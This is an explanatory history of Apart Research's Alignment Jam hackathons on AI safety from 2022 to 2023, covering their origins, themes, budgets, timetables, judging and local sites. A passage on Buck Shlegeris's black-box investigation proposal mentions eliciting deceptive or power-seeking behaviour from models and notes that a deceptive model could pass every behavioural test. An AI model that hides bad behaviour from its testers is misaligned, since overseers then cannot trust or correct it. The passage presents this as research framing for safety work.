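# Apart Research's first Alignment Jams: how the weekend AI safety hackathons began and were run, 2022–2023

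## Why Apart Research started the Alignment Jams

The Alignment Jams are weekend hackathons on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Apart Research, a non-profit research institute, opened the first one on 30 September 2022 and now calls the series the Apart Sprints. At each event, small teams choose a question about AI systems, research it for about two days, and submit a short report for judging.

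AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, including systems far more capable than present ones. The first jam was about language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT-3 that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions or continue a story. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the predictions improve, without anyone writing out the rules the program follows. The result is a neural network whose workings are hard even for its makers to understand. Interpretability researchers try to find out why a network produces the outputs it does. In mechanistic interpretability, they look inside the network, for instance at single units called neurons, and try to reconstruct the procedure these parts carry out.

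A hackathon is a short event, usually lasting a weekend, at which small teams build or study something from scratch. Game developers call their version a game jam and hold many of them on itch.io, a website for independent games. Apart also used itch.io for its early events, so participants in 2022 signed up by clicking a button marked "Join jam".

### Esben Kran and the founding of Apart

Apart's founder, Esben Kran, worked on games and brain-computer interfaces before AI safety. In his profile hosted by Apart Research, he writes that he co-founded an independent game studio, which won publishing deals with Xbox and Nintendo, but decided that games would not have the impact he wanted. He compared 14 technologies and shortlisted AI safety, but chose brain-computer interfaces because he thought AI was too dual-use, meaning too easily turned to harm. He studied cognitive science, set up a brain-imaging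 laboratory at Aarhus University in Denmark, and trained a neural network to classify thoughts from brain data.

In 2022 Kran went to the San Francisco Bay Area to try his luck in the brain-computer industry. Conversations there with AI safety researchers and entrepreneurs made him reconsider when artificial general intelligence might arrive. He also noticed that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was already writing more than 15% of his code. He founded Apart soon afterwards, before it announced its first hackathon on 12 September 2022. Kran ran the institute until 2025. Apart Research told its donors that he became chairman of the board that year and stayed on as interim chief executive while it looked for a successor.

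Kran's stated reasons for the format are about how people get into AI safety research, not about the game studio, although he had held an itch.io account since 2016.

### The case for a low-commitment way in

Kran made that case most fully when he introduced AI Safety Ideas, a website where researchers could post open questions for anyone to pick up. The *Apart Research* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion happens, dates his post to 17 October 2022. The first jam had ended two weeks earlier, so the post was not a plan for it, but the thinking was probably older. By then the site had been in development on and off for four months and open in trial form for a while, and Apart had already sent first-jam participants there for project ideas.

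As Kran saw it, a newcomer in 2022 could either take a part-time course with a small project at the end or fly to London or Berkeley for three months of full-time, paid study and research on a programme such as SERI MATS, where established researchers mentor newcomers. He rated both highly but found no option that let anyone do actual research, took little time and could grow with demand. Visas, jobs, studies, money and rejection kept people out of the residential programmes, and an option that required less commitment could reach them. He also expected such an option to attract more senior and more active people than the courses did.

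The invitations to the jams followed this reasoning. In *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, Kran (2022) addressed mid-career professionals first, welcomed people who could not code, and told readers to come even if they were free for only part of the weekend. He also gave a reason that the October post lacks. The pressure to perform at a top level seemed to be driving some people out of AI safety, and he wanted them to try it in a spirit of fun.

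This argument is fairly strong on access but weaker on learning, because three months leave time for a mentor's criticism and a second attempt, and two days mostly do not. Apart's own account of the jams has since moved in that direction. By late 2025 Apart Research was presenting the hackathon as a broad first stage, from which the most promising teams go on to a few weeks of supported work and then to a fellowship of four to six months. It was by then emphasising selection at least as much as access, which had been the emphasis in 2022.

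Kran also warned that newcomers who had not thought hard about alignment might stumble on ideas that make AI more capable and handle them carelessly, or might work through other people's research agendas without forming views of their own. A reader of the October post worried that the questions on the site all followed one standard picture of AI risk and could put off people with different ideas. Kran agreed that the site leaned that way for the time being. These worries apply to the jams too, because Apart offered teams the same list for inspiration.

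### Shlegeris's post and the choice of a first topic

For its first event, Apart needed a subject that newcomers could start on within an hour of arriving. It took one from *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Shlegeris started from the familiar comparison of interpretability with neuroscience and pointed out that psychologists also learn how minds work, by watching behaviour. He wanted more people to study language models the same way, using only their inputs and outputs.

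Shlegeris published the post on 6 May 2022, and much of it is practical advice. He recommends that investigators spend a lot of time writing with the models and learn their quirks. He also suggests specific experiments, such as checking whether a model correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is", ideally on models of several sizes. Investigators can also change a text a little at a time and watch how the predictions shift, which helps show whether a model follows the meaning of a passage or relies on a superficial cue. He also recommends looking for natural-looking text that makes a model do something very strange.

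He saw several uses for people with this skill. They could tell interpretability researchers which behaviours were worth explaining. They could build demonstrations in which current models show small versions of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that worries researchers, and find inputs that lead a model to misbehave, which developers could use in adversarial training, where a model is trained on the cases where it fails. He thought the work would suit analytical people who love language but not mathematics or computer science. A reader who asked how much machine learning one needed was told that a little probably helps but is not very important. He also guessed that investigators would do better if somebody wrote simple code tools for them, and Apart promised its participants ready-made scripts.

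Readers raised two doubts in the comments on Shlegeris's post. The first was how watching a model's behaviour could help against deception, since a deceptive system's behaviour looks fine. Shlegeris had partly allowed for this, writing that he would not want to rely on the method to solve the whole problem. The method is useful where people can find inputs that bring out bad behaviour, but it would not catch a model that behaves well under every test anyone thinks of. The second doubt was that knowledge of a particular model would be worthless within months, once newer models replaced it. Shlegeris expected some of the knowledge to carry over, and probably the methods too, but admitted that he had little idea how much.

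The objection about newer models matters more for a weekend event. It is serious if a jam is meant to produce lasting findings, but minor if the jam is meant to teach people how to run an experiment, because the method is still useful after the model is replaced.

The jam announcement, *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon* (2022), says Shlegeris's post inspired it and invites readers to become "the AI psychologist of the future". When a commenter asked how the organisers chose the topic, Kran replied that it gives qualitative results very quickly, that everyone can relate to it, and that most people can contribute because the subject is language. Teams already had good small projects to imitate, and the parent discipline, cognitive psychology, gave the work a clear structure. These reasons are as much about convenience as importance, which seems right for a first attempt. One participant,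 who had had no real interest in AI safety before, later told Apart that Shlegeris's texts had sparked their curiosity and made them more confident that they could do good work. Apart chose that testimonial for its next invitation, so it shows that the topic could have this effect but not how often it did.

### What the first jam was meant to test

Apart treated the first jam as a trial of the format. In the announcement, *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon*, the organisers asked whether hackathons work well for producing real research results and ideas, for increasing participants' research experience, and as a scalable way for people to join the alignment community and work on well-defined problems. Apart also published a second version of the announcement, which says research "confidence" instead of "experience".

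The change of word matters when judging the outcome, because people can leave a weekend more confident without being more able, and a questionnaire measures confidence far more easily than ability. Apart also set no threshold for success on any of the three questions. It said only that it expected to repeat the hackathon with other research agendas if it succeeded.

Ten days after the first jam opened, Kran (2022) was already inviting people, in *Results from the language model hackathon*, to a November jam on interpretability. By then he had seven projects to judge by. They showed that teams could finish something in a weekend, but it was too early to tell whether any of the work would last or whether the format would scale.

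### The jams from September 2022 to April 2023

Apart ran seven jams in under seven months.

| Date | Theme | Opening speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September–2 October 2022 | Language models | Ian McKenzie |
| 11–13 November 2022 | Interpretability | Neel Nanda |
| 16–18 December 2022 | AI testing | Haydn Belfield |
| 20–23 January 2023 | Mechanistic interpretability | Neel Nanda |
| 10–13 February 2023 | Scalable oversight | Gabriel Recchia |
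| 24–26 March 2023 | AI governance | Michael Aird |
| 14–16 April 2023 | Interpretability, second edition | Neel Nanda |

McKenzie spoke on inverse scaling, the pattern in which larger language models do worse at a task than smaller ones. The theme then moved from psychology to interpretability, which Alignment Jam (2022) called "the modern AI neuroscience" on its November sign-up page. Three of the seven jams were about interpretability, and Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, opened all three. He also judged the November entries, according to *Results from the interpretability hackathon* (2022). For January, Alignment Jam (2023) narrowed the theme to reverse-engineering neural networks and pointed teams to Nanda's list of more than 200 research ideas.

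Apart justified the December theme by pointing to events outside the field. In *Join the AI Testing Hackathon this Friday*, Kran (2022) argued that the European Union's AI Act and the standards being developed by NIST, the American standards agency, would require safety testing, and that ChatGPT had made the need clearer. AI safety researchers had written relatively little on how to do it. Belfield therefore opened by discussing AI governance and why testing mattered at that moment, and Kran followed with a short introduction to safety benchmarks, as Apart Research later reported.

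The February jam was about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check without help. Recchia gave the keynote and judged the entries with Ruiqi Zhong, according to Apart's *Automated Sandwiching and Quantifying Human-LLM Cooperation* (2023). In March Apart tried its first jam without a technical subject and called it an ideathon. Teams wrote proposals on set policy cases, and Aird, who led AI governance research at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gave the talk. The April jam returned to interpretability. Lausanne AI Alignment's *AI safety Hackathon* page, for a local jam site in Switzerland, lists it as the seventh jam.

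The series continued through 2023 on a looser schedule. Apart Research's *Apart Newsletter #28* listed the next jam, on safety verification and benchmarks, for 26 May. A jam on safety benchmarks followed in the summer, and one participant's project page, *π Benchmarks for safety*, lists it as the ninth. The *Agency Foundations Challenge* ran from 8 to 24 September, much longer than a weekend. A November jam covered evaluations, which test what AI models can and will do, and a winning team released recordings of its meetings as a podcast, Into AI Safety's *HACKATHON*.

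Apart Research's 2023 funding application, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, incorrectly gives November 2022 as the start of the jams. The announcement and results of the language model jam put the start at the end of September.

### Who paid, and what a jam cost

The first jam cost little in cash. Apart gave out $2,000 in prizes, and Kran thanked Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, for $1,000 of it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts risks from advanced AI among its focus areas, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons, or about $32,500 per hackathon. In its write-up of the February jam, Apart also offered local organisers a chance of funding with Open Philanthropy's support.

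Two later figures are much lower. In 2023 Apart applied for $50,000 to run five hackathons, or $10,000 each. It budgeted $35,000 for a project manager, $10,000 for prizes, and $5,000 for everything else, including marketing, software, computing and travel. In late 2025 Apart told donors that about $12,500 would launch one more hackathon for 300 or more people, or roughly $42 per person.

The cost of a jam did not necessarily fall by more than half. Open Philanthropy described its grants only as support for hosting the events, and the money may have paid for salaries and for building up the operation. The 2025 figure is the cost of adding one event at an existing organisation. By then Apart had about four full-time staff and its systems were in place, and partners separately gave each team $400 of free computing. The 2023 budget also left out most of the founders' time, and a separate grant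 helped cover Apart's operations.

The 2023 budget is the most useful of the three for somebody planning a similar weekend, because it shows where the money goes. One person's salary took 70% of it and prizes took a fifth. Pay for eight staff made up nearly three-quarters of Apart's 2025 appeal for $954,800, which a donor examined in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. Apart explained there that general funding for this kind of community-building came mostly from three funders, including Open Philanthropy, and that another of the three had just turned Apart down for lack of money.

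## Preparing, running and judging a weekend

Teams at an Alignment Jam had about two days, and a newcomer can easily spend the first installing software and looking for a research question. Apart tried to do this work in advance.

### Starter resources

Once they had a theme and a speaker, the organisers put together code templates, reading lists and project ideas so that participants could begin at once. For the November 2022 jam on interpretability, Apart promised templates that would let teams do research "instead of browsing Stack Overflow", a question-and-answer site for programmers. It also linked to tutorials, published papers and a list of project ideas. One idea was to reconstruct a network's input from the activity of its neurons. Another was to measure how much a model's performance drops when it is designed to be easier to interpret. Apart still hosts a set of templates in a public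 code repository called interpretability-starter.

Kran later gave other organisers a rule of thumb for starter code, in a comment on a hackathon track run by students at Georgia Tech. Ideally, a participant can reach a project worth submitting by copying a repository and typing two commands, or by working through a Google Colab notebook, a web page where code runs on Google's computers. Organisers can test this before the event. Kran wrote that Apart had rarely if ever seen teams hand in the template itself, because small changes were enough to make a project original. That is an organiser's impression, and small changes can also produce small results.

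Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* laid out such a route for the January 2023 jam. Participants first watched his one-hour video on the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They then skimmed a demonstration of TransformerLens, his software library for loading a model, reading its internal values and changing them. Finally, they copied the demonstration into a Colab notebook, which comes with a free graphics processor, and picked a problem from his list of 200. The library could load 12 toy language models of one to four layers, so nobody had to train one first.

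Nanda graded his problems by difficulty and expected participants to make progress on any problem rated A and perhaps on some rated B. People who wanted to write little code could use Neuroscope, his tool for viewing the texts that most strongly activate each neuron. They would guess what a neuron responds to from what its texts had in common, then test the guess by typing in new text.

In the guide, Nanda called the bar for entry "still far from zero" and thought two days too short to learn the prerequisites properly, so he advised people to choose a problem first and look things up when they got stuck. He thought small invented tasks gave the best chance of a satisfying conclusion, because the researcher already knows what task the model is performing. He said teams studying toy language models should not expect to finish. He would also call the weekend a success for someone who submitted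 nothing but learned a lot, a different standard from Kran's two commands.

### The opening talk

In the opening talk in November, the organisers introduced the hackathon and the starter code, and Nanda explained how to interpret transformers with EasyTransformer, the library he later renamed TransformerLens. Participants could then use the same library to try his methods on their own questions. The recording of the talk runs for an hour and a half.

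Belfield's December talk was mainly meant to motivate participants, and only Kran's introduction to benchmarks dealt with method. This suited the broad theme, which included benchmarks, attacks on models and mathematical verification, because no single tool would have served every team. It also meant that more of the guidance on method had to come from the starter resources, which participants singled out for praise in the feedback Apart Research collected.

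In January Nanda gave the talk, wrote the guide and the problem list, built the main software, and then judged the entries. Mathwin and Corlouer's *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* came second. In his comments, Nanda was pleased to see his own demonstration in use and called the project "the kind of work that I wanted to come out of this hackathon". Beginners gain a lot when one expert sets the direction and then responds to their work, but the arrangement probably also favoured projects that fitted that expert's view of the field.

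### Teams and reports

Apart set the team size at one to six people in November and December, two to six in January and February, and one to five in March. It did not enforce these limits. In January, Lo worked alone on *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons* and took third place, and another of the four winning teams listed nine names. Teams averaged about three people, with roughly 70 people producing 25 entries in November and 34 producing 11 in December.

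Apart tried several ways of matching participants who arrived without a team, and Kran concluded that matching people by shared ideas worked better than matching them by similar backgrounds. The best system he found was to have people brainstorm before the event, share their ideas online and form teams around those ideas.

Each team submitted a PDF report that summarised its findings and discussed them in the context of AI safety. The one-page template that Alignment Jam (2023) supplied for the March governance jam has a title, the authors' names, an introductory paragraph, the name of the policy case, two headed sections and acknowledgements. The introduction was meant to give readers and judges a quick overview. Teams could change the layout, but the organisers said that a standard one helps judges evaluate the projects. The template is enough for a policy proposal, but a team reporting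 an experiment would also need to describe its method and results. Publishing well-documented code also earned such teams credit under the judging criteria.

The January teams also used a form on itch.io to say where they were taking part and whether they wanted to work towards publishing. Five of the 15 said yes, eight said maybe and two said no.

Organisers also have to decide who can see the entries. In December Apart held one back as an information hazard, meaning that its contents could do harm if they spread. This needs planning, because itch.io normally lists an entry publicly as soon as a team submits it. A host can hide the list until the deadline, but anyone with a direct link can still open an entry, according to the site's guide for organisers, *Hosting a game jam*.

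### The timetable

The November jam began at 6 pm Central European Time on Friday with the introduction and the talk, after which participants split into teams. They started work at 7:30 pm over a free dinner. Reports were due at 2 pm on Sunday, which gave teams 42 and a half hours, including two nights, rather than the 48 hours of research Apart had advertised. Judging began immediately after the deadline. The winning teams presented their projects at the awards ceremony at 6 pm, and from 7 pm people ate and socialised.

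This timetable meant that everything ended on Sunday, while people were still together and interested in each other's work, but it left little time to read. Submissions on itch.io closed at 2:15 pm and voting ended at 5:30 pm, so anyone who wanted to read all 25 entries had less than eight minutes for each. The deadline was also hard on Americans, because 2:15 pm in Paris is 5:15 am in California. A team there had all of Saturday but almost none of Sunday.

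Apart changed the second half of the timetable in December. Work began half an hour earlier, and reports were due at 6 pm on Sunday, when each team also gave a five-minute presentation. Community voting then ran for three days, and everyone who had submitted a project could rate the others. After that, the judges met to choose the winners, and Apart planned to announce them in a live stream on Thursday.

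| | November 2022 | December 2022 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work begins | Friday 7:30 pm | Friday 7 pm | Friday 7:30 pm |
| Reports due | Sunday 2 pm | Sunday 6 pm | Monday 4 am |
| Same deadline in California | Sunday 5 am | Sunday 9 am | Sunday evening |
| Community voting | Sunday afternoon | Sunday to Wednesday | From Monday |
| Awards | Sunday 6 pm | Thursday | Wednesday 6 pm |

The extra hours on Sunday in the December timetable may help teams more than they seem to. Kran observed that teams often have no working code, or even no idea, on Sunday morning and still submit a project that wins the top prize. If a team has found nothing promising before 11 am, the time Kran mentioned, it has three hours left under the November timetable and seven under the December one. Presentations let every team show its work, not only the winners. They took less than an hour of speaking time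 with 11 entries, but 25 entries would have needed more than two hours. The December teams also had to come back for the result on a weekday, three days before Christmas.

The March timetable in *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* was a compromise. It gave voters and judges more than an afternoon, brought the awards a day sooner than in December, and let Americans use nearly the whole weekend. Its deadline was 4 am on Monday, about the same hour as in the January and February jams. The main drawback was that this encouraged European teams to work through Sunday night.

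Kran advised organisers not to run hackathons longer than a weekend. He wrote that people who are free only on those two days stay away from longer events because they expect to lose to people who can also work on weekdays. He also found that people given three weeks spend much less time on a project than people given one weekend, though he gave no figures. One-day events had not worked well for Apart either, except for brainstorming.

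### The judging criteria

In November, participants rated each other's entries from one to five stars on five criteria. Apart gave machine learning (ML) safety twice the weight of the others.

| Criterion | Weight | What raters had to consider |
|---|---|---|
| ML safety | 2 | How well the team argues that its result informs long-term alignment and the understanding of neural networks |
| Interpretability | 1 | Whether the project informs the field, for instance with a new method |
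| Novelty | 1 | Whether the results are new and surprising |
| Generality | 1 | Whether the team tested its hypothesis on more than one or two cases |
| Reproducibility | 1 | Whether others can easily repeat the work and would get the same results |

An invented example shows how counting safety twice could change a ranking. In the order of the table, project A scores 5, 3, 3, 2 and 3, and project B scores 2, 4, 4, 4 and 3. B leads on the plain average, 3.4 to 3.2. With safety counted twice and the totals divided by six, the sum of the weights, A leads 3.5 to 3.17. One strong argument about safety puts A ahead, even though B did better on three of the other four criteria and equalled A on the last.

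Itch.io did not make this calculation. Its overall rank is a plain average of all the criteria, and it gives no overall rank if the host has marked one criterion as primary. The November results list the entries by ML safety score, with no overall rank, so Apart had evidently made safety the primary criterion. The public order therefore depended on safety alone, which favours project A even more than the double weight does.

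Applying the weights to the voters' scores from that weekend would have left the same four entries at the top in the same order. The weights could still have influenced the research, because participants use the criteria to decide what to work on, as Kran later stressed to other organisers. By January Apart no longer listed weights. Kran later advised using about three criteria: progress on the topic, impact on AI safety, and the quality or reproducibility of the work.

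### How votes and judges combined

Apart used itch.io's rating queue in November to keep participants from rating only their friends' entries or those with the most eye-catching titles. The queue gave each voter five entries to rate before they could choose others, and it picked these at random so that every entry would get some attention. Voting produced 1,085 ratings. Each review consisted of five ratings, so there were 217 reviews, or about nine per project. If all of the roughly 70 submitters had reviewed their five entries, there would have been about 350 reviews.

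A project with few reviews can get a high average by luck, so itch.io marks it down. A site administrator who posts as leafo explained the formula in *JSON export of jam results + results discussion* (2019):

final score = average score × √(min(1, number of ratings ÷ median number of ratings))

The median is the middle number of ratings when entries are ordered by how many they received. An entry with at least that many ratings keeps its average score. The November scores fit this formula with a median of nine. For example, itch.io reduced the average safety score of one entry with seven ratings from 2.43 to 2.14.

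The judges considered the votes but did not have to follow them. Apart recorded their decision as a separate criterion, "Judge's choice", using an itch.io feature that lets hosts enter a ranking by hand. In November Nanda and Kran made the final choice, which differed widely from the vote. Their four winners had ranked fourth, tenth, eighth and third on ML safety. The entry that voters ranked first on safety won nothing, although it also had the highest average across all five criteria, with or without the double weight.

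The vote was even less reliable in January. The judges gave third place to Lo's project, which only four people had rated. Voters had ranked it twelfth of 15 on ML safety and fifth on mechanistic interpretability. If one of them had given it three more stars for safety, its average would have risen from 2.75 to 3.5, above the entry ranked fourth. The correction for few ratings did not help, because it compares an entry's number of ratings with the median, which was four or lower that weekend. Voters and judges agreed more closely on Mathwin and Corlouer's project, which had seven ratings. Voters ranked it first on mechanistic interpretability and fourth on safety, and the judges placed it second.

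The judges were not necessarily right when they disagreed with the voters. They had more expertise, but there were only one or two of them. The best evidence that their choices were not arbitrary comes from December, when Belfield and Kran ranked the entries separately and picked the same top four and the same honourable mention. There are 330 ways to choose four of the eleven entries, so they are unlikely to have agreed by chance. A reader of the results still asked to see the two judgments listed separately, which would also have shown how far the judges' reasons agreed.

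Another weakness of voting by participants is that they are rating their competitors. A public vote would probably be worse because, according to the itch.io guide, it invites fake accounts and rewards whoever has the most friends, especially when there are prizes. Leaving the final decision to judges limits the harm from either kind of vote.

Organisers should also decide whether they may enter their own jam. In January, voters ranked *TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kran and three teammates, first on both safety and novelty, again with four ratings. It was not among the winners, and Apart named Nanda as the judge who made the final choice. But Kran's name was on the entry, so voters could see that they were rating the host's work. Organisers could avoid this by entering outside the competition.

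The judges also wrote comments, which gave expert criticism even to teams that won nothing. The feedback on Kran's project, for instance, questioned a claim that some parts of the network were redundant, because the team had not shown what happened when it removed them. The criteria suited some projects better than others. *Trafo Mech Int on the web!*, Heimersheim and Ng's January entry, was a web app that draws standard interpretability plots, and voters ranked it first for reproducibility. One judge loved it but had "no idea" how to compare it with the others for a prize, since it was a tool and not really research. A separate prize for tools would have avoided that comparison.

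After the first jam, Apart raised the total prize money slightly, to $2,200 for each of the next three. In November, a team could win up to $1,000.

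## Taking part online or at a local site

Some participants in each Alignment Jam worked together at a jam site, a local venue where a host provided a room and food, while others took part from home. They all had the same theme, opening talk and deadline, and competed for the same prizes.

### GatherTown and Discord

For the first jam, Apart had one physical site and a virtual venue in GatherTown, a website where visitors move small figures around a map and talk by video with whoever is close by. The organisers presented at the site and shared their screen to GatherTown at the same time. Kran reported afterwards that this had worked well, except that sharing the screen prevented them from recording the presentation, so participants who joined on Saturday had no way to catch up on it.

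GatherTown also turned out to be a bad place for questions and answers, because a spoken answer there reaches only the people nearby. For the November jam, Apart moved the opening talk, questions, discussion and the search for teammates to Discord, a chat service with separate channels for each subject, and kept GatherTown as a place to work. Written answers on Discord stay visible to every team. In *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, Kran told everyone, including people at the physical sites, to join the Discord.

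In December, Kran asked for volunteer mentors in *Join the AI Testing Hackathon this Friday*. Mentors would answer questions on Discord when they had time and perhaps call participants who needed more help. He also promised that Apart would record everything, which solved the problem latecomers had at the first jam.

Kran also advised treating GatherTown like a real room, which he thought the organisers of the first jam had not done enough. In his view, they should have walked around between the online groups, encouraged teams to stay in the space, and always had a volunteer there. He recommended making the virtual room slightly too small for the expected number of people, because some will not come and a crowded event is more fun than an empty one. Just before the first jam's opening talks, he removed half of the chairs and felt this made the event much more personal.

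### From one site to eleven

Any local machine learning or AI safety group could offer to host a site. Kran announced three for November 2022, in London, Aarhus and Tallinn, and Paris and Atlanta joined before the weekend. Apart Research listed five for December as well, in Paris, Mexico City, Aarhus, Oxford and the Netherlands. Kran had expected that jam to be mostly online because of end-of-year deadlines and Christmas.

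The number of local sites roughly doubled in January 2023. *Robustness and Evolution*, an issue of Apart's newsletter ML Safety Report, named ten cities, including Stanford, Stockholm and Tel Aviv. One project came from an eleventh city, Budapest.

The submission page of Alignment Jam (2023) shows how the work was divided that weekend. Of the 15 projects, 14 gave a location:

| Location | Projects |
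|---|---|
| Online | 6 |
| London | 2 |
| Edinburgh | 2 |
| Copenhagen | 1 |
| Oxford | 1 |
| Budapest | 1 |
| Israel | 1 |

More than half of these projects therefore came from physical sites, but no site had more than two. No project listed Stockholm, Stanford, Paris, Berkeley or Pittsburgh as its location. Even if the fifteenth project came from one of them, at least four of the eleven cities had no entry. Some of those sites may never have opened, or their teams may not have finished, so a list of announced cities probably overstates the number of places where people did research.

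Apart continued to add sites. In *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*, it promised 12 locations for the March ideathon and then listed 14, including Ho Chi Minh City, São Paulo and Toronto.

### Sign-ups, turnout and hours worked

About half of the people who signed up for each of the first three jams went on to submit a project.

| Jam | Sign-ups | Submitters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
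| September–October 2022 | 29 | 15 | 52% |
| November 2022 | 147 | about 70 | 48% |
| December 2022 | 63 | 34 | 54% |

Attendance may have been a little higher, because these figures leave out anyone who came but submitted nothing. The share was only slightly lower in November, although that jam was five times the size of the first. Asking people to be realistic about attending did not raise it much. Kran had told people to sign up for the first jam only if they expected to come, and on the November sign-up page Alignment Jam asked people to cancel if they would not be taking part.

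Participants in the first jam worked for an average of 17 of the event's 44 hours. By December Kran put the average for the earlier jams at 16 hours. If the 17-hour average holds for all 15 participants, the seven projects averaged about 36 hours of work each, or roughly one person's working week. That is much less than "48 hours of research" suggests for a team of two or three.

Individual participation varied widely around the averages. A couple of participants in the first jam joined on Saturday and spent only a few hours on their projects, and another won a prize while also attending a retreat. Kran mentioned these cases in his invitations. Lausanne AI Alignment was just as relaxed about attendance at its April 2023 site, where it welcomed people who wanted to drop in for four hours and help. Flexible attendance suits newcomers but is harder for teammates who have planned around a full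 weekend. The Budapest site dealt with this in March 2023 by asking people when they were free and matching them with others who could commit the same amount of time.

### What a local host has to do

Apart found the speakers and provided funding and mentoring, so hosts did not need a technical background. A host who ran three jams in London valued them because the site could offer technical content without much effort spent guiding attendees. Hosts still had to get people into a room and keep them working for two days.

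The most detailed advice comes from an organiser in Budapest, who hosted the jams for a fairly new group and used them mainly to reach students unfamiliar with AI safety. Turnout there was hard to predict. About 13 people signed up for the first event, ten came, and seven stayed for most of it. About 45 applied for the second, about half came, and fewer stayed throughout. Catering for half of the sign-ups would have left the first event three or four meals short but been about right for the second.

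The organiser recommends asking people to confirm their attendance shortly before the event. For a Friday start, the email should go out on Wednesday, with a deadline of Thursday afternoon or evening. When the organiser asked sooner, many people confirmed but did not come. Each evening, the host should also ask who is coming the next day and when. The Budapest site once ordered a meal just before several people left.

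More than 40 unstructured hours may put newcomers off, so the organiser suggests publishing a schedule with the sign-up form and setting shorter goals at the site. Teams first read the starter resources and think of three to five project ideas, then choose one, write a short proposal and present it to the hosts or the other teams for feedback. Halfway through the weekend, they can show their progress and explain their next steps. These goals should be flexible, because some teams would rather work until the last minute than give a final presentation.

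Moving questions to Discord let Apart reach several sites at once, but in the Budapest organiser's experience, new people do not post there. Hosts can remedy this by visiting each team about twice a day and at lunch, asking how the work and the people are doing, and helping them write a question for the mentors if nobody at the site can answer it. Hosts should also remind participants of the starter resources after the opening talk, since people tend to forget them or fail to find them.

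Teams can also struggle when one member dominates the discussion, or knows much more than the others without noticing. On Budapest's sign-up form, people can say whether they would like to work with other newcomers or with more experienced participants. Somebody who has chosen an experienced team is more likely to see the difference in knowledge as a chance to learn. The organiser recommends more frequent visits to teams that seem to be struggling and, if possible, private conversations. It also helps to have one person in each team who knows the field a little and is good with people.

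The physical room should be slightly too big, the opposite of Kran's advice for GatherTown. Teams in a shared room disturb each other, and some talk much more than others, so a second room for the louder teams is useful. A university may lend rooms for free. Other venues are hard to get for a weekend, and the host has to book them well in advance, before knowing how many people will come.

Food caused more trouble in Budapest than the organiser had expected. The site served vegan food, but many vegan restaurants opened too late to deliver breakfast to people who arrived at nine. One order came more than an hour late, and the organiser had to collect it. A second host could stay with the participants when this happens. The organiser also advises testing the wifi and the loudspeaker, and having a spare laptop for the talk.

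### What a site costs

Apart allowed the Budapest site $75 per person. It gave hosts virtual payment cards at first, but later stopped and recommended that they apply for funding themselves. This made hosting harder for new groups, which had to find funding as well as a room.

*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes organising one of the 17 sites of a recent, much larger Apart event. Thirty-three people came on the Friday, and 25 of them submitted a report. The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee.

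| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Seven meals and snacks | $1,594 |
| House for three nights | $528 |
| Furniture, audio-visual equipment, power and materials | $411 |
| AI tools | $329 |
| Travel for participants from other cities | $306 |
| Advertising | $177 |
| Local transport and other costs | $84 |

Apart paid about $3,030 of this, and the local group, AI Safety Colombia, paid the rest. Food cost about $48 per person, well within Budapest's $75, but it is unclear whether the $75 also had to cover the venue. The Bogotá house also accommodated participants from other cities, which a site for local students would not need to do.

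The $104 is the cost of adding one site to an existing event. It excludes the prizes, judging and submission platform, which Apart provided centrally, and the organisers' time, which was unpaid. The main organiser had a full-time job, started six weeks before the event and did most of the work on nights and weekends. The organiser said that time limited the site more than money or talent did. A group that had to pay somebody for those weeks could easily spend more on wages than on everything in the table.

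Running several sites adds work. Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues hosted the same event in Mérida and Guadalajara at once, with remote participants from the rest of the country. They accepted the extra logistics because a single city would have excluded communities they wanted to reach (*Running two AI safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, 2026).

### What the participant surveys can show

Apart asked participants after each of the first three jams how likely they were to work in the field.

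| Jam | What the question was about | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2022 | Working in alignment | 12.5% |
| November 2022 | Working on interpretability | 7.5 percentage points, from 52.5% to 60% |
| December 2022 | Working on AI safety | 10 percentage points |

These numbers do not form a trend, because each question was about a different kind of work. The first number is also ambiguous. For somebody who starts with a 40% chance, a rise of 12.5 percentage points leads to 52.5%, but a rise of 12.5% of the starting figure leads to only 45%.

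The November survey had 28 replies, from an event with about 70 submitters. People who enjoyed the weekend were probably more willing to fill in the form, so the average rise may be too high for the whole group. If all 28 were submitters and the others had not changed their minds, the average rise among the 70 would have been 3 points. The people who replied were also already keen, since they put their chance of working on interpretability at more than half before the jam.

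Without a comparison group, it is also hard to know how much of the rise the jam caused. ChatGPT came out two weeks before the December jam and could have made anyone more interested in AI safety that month. Apart could have put the same questions to people who signed up but did not come, though this comparison would be imperfect because they may have been less interested from the start. A site with more applicants than places could get a better comparison by choosing participants at random and surveying both those admitted and those turned away.

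The surveys also asked people what they intended to do just as they were leaving an exciting weekend, when intentions are likely to be strongest. The Budapest organiser warns hosts not to expect everyone who enjoyed the event to sign up for the group's next course. A second survey six months later, asking what people had done, would have been more informative than a larger first one. In Bogotá, 14 of the 16 people who answered a survey said they were trying to move into AI safety work, but Gelves also advised readers to treat that figure with caution.

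The feedback suggests that people liked the events. Participants rated their willingness to recommend the jam at 9 out of 10 in November and 8 in December, and the testimonials were generally positive. The Budapest organiser twice forgot the feedback form and now recommends having everyone fill it in during the closing session, which would also bring in replies from less enthusiastic people.

### Growth since the first jams

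By November 2025, Apart Research counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports across 45 hackathons. Its largest event, held that month with BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, had more than 1,000 participants and 15 local groups. In early 2026, Apart Research put its totals at more than 6,000 participants, 55 events and 200 locations.

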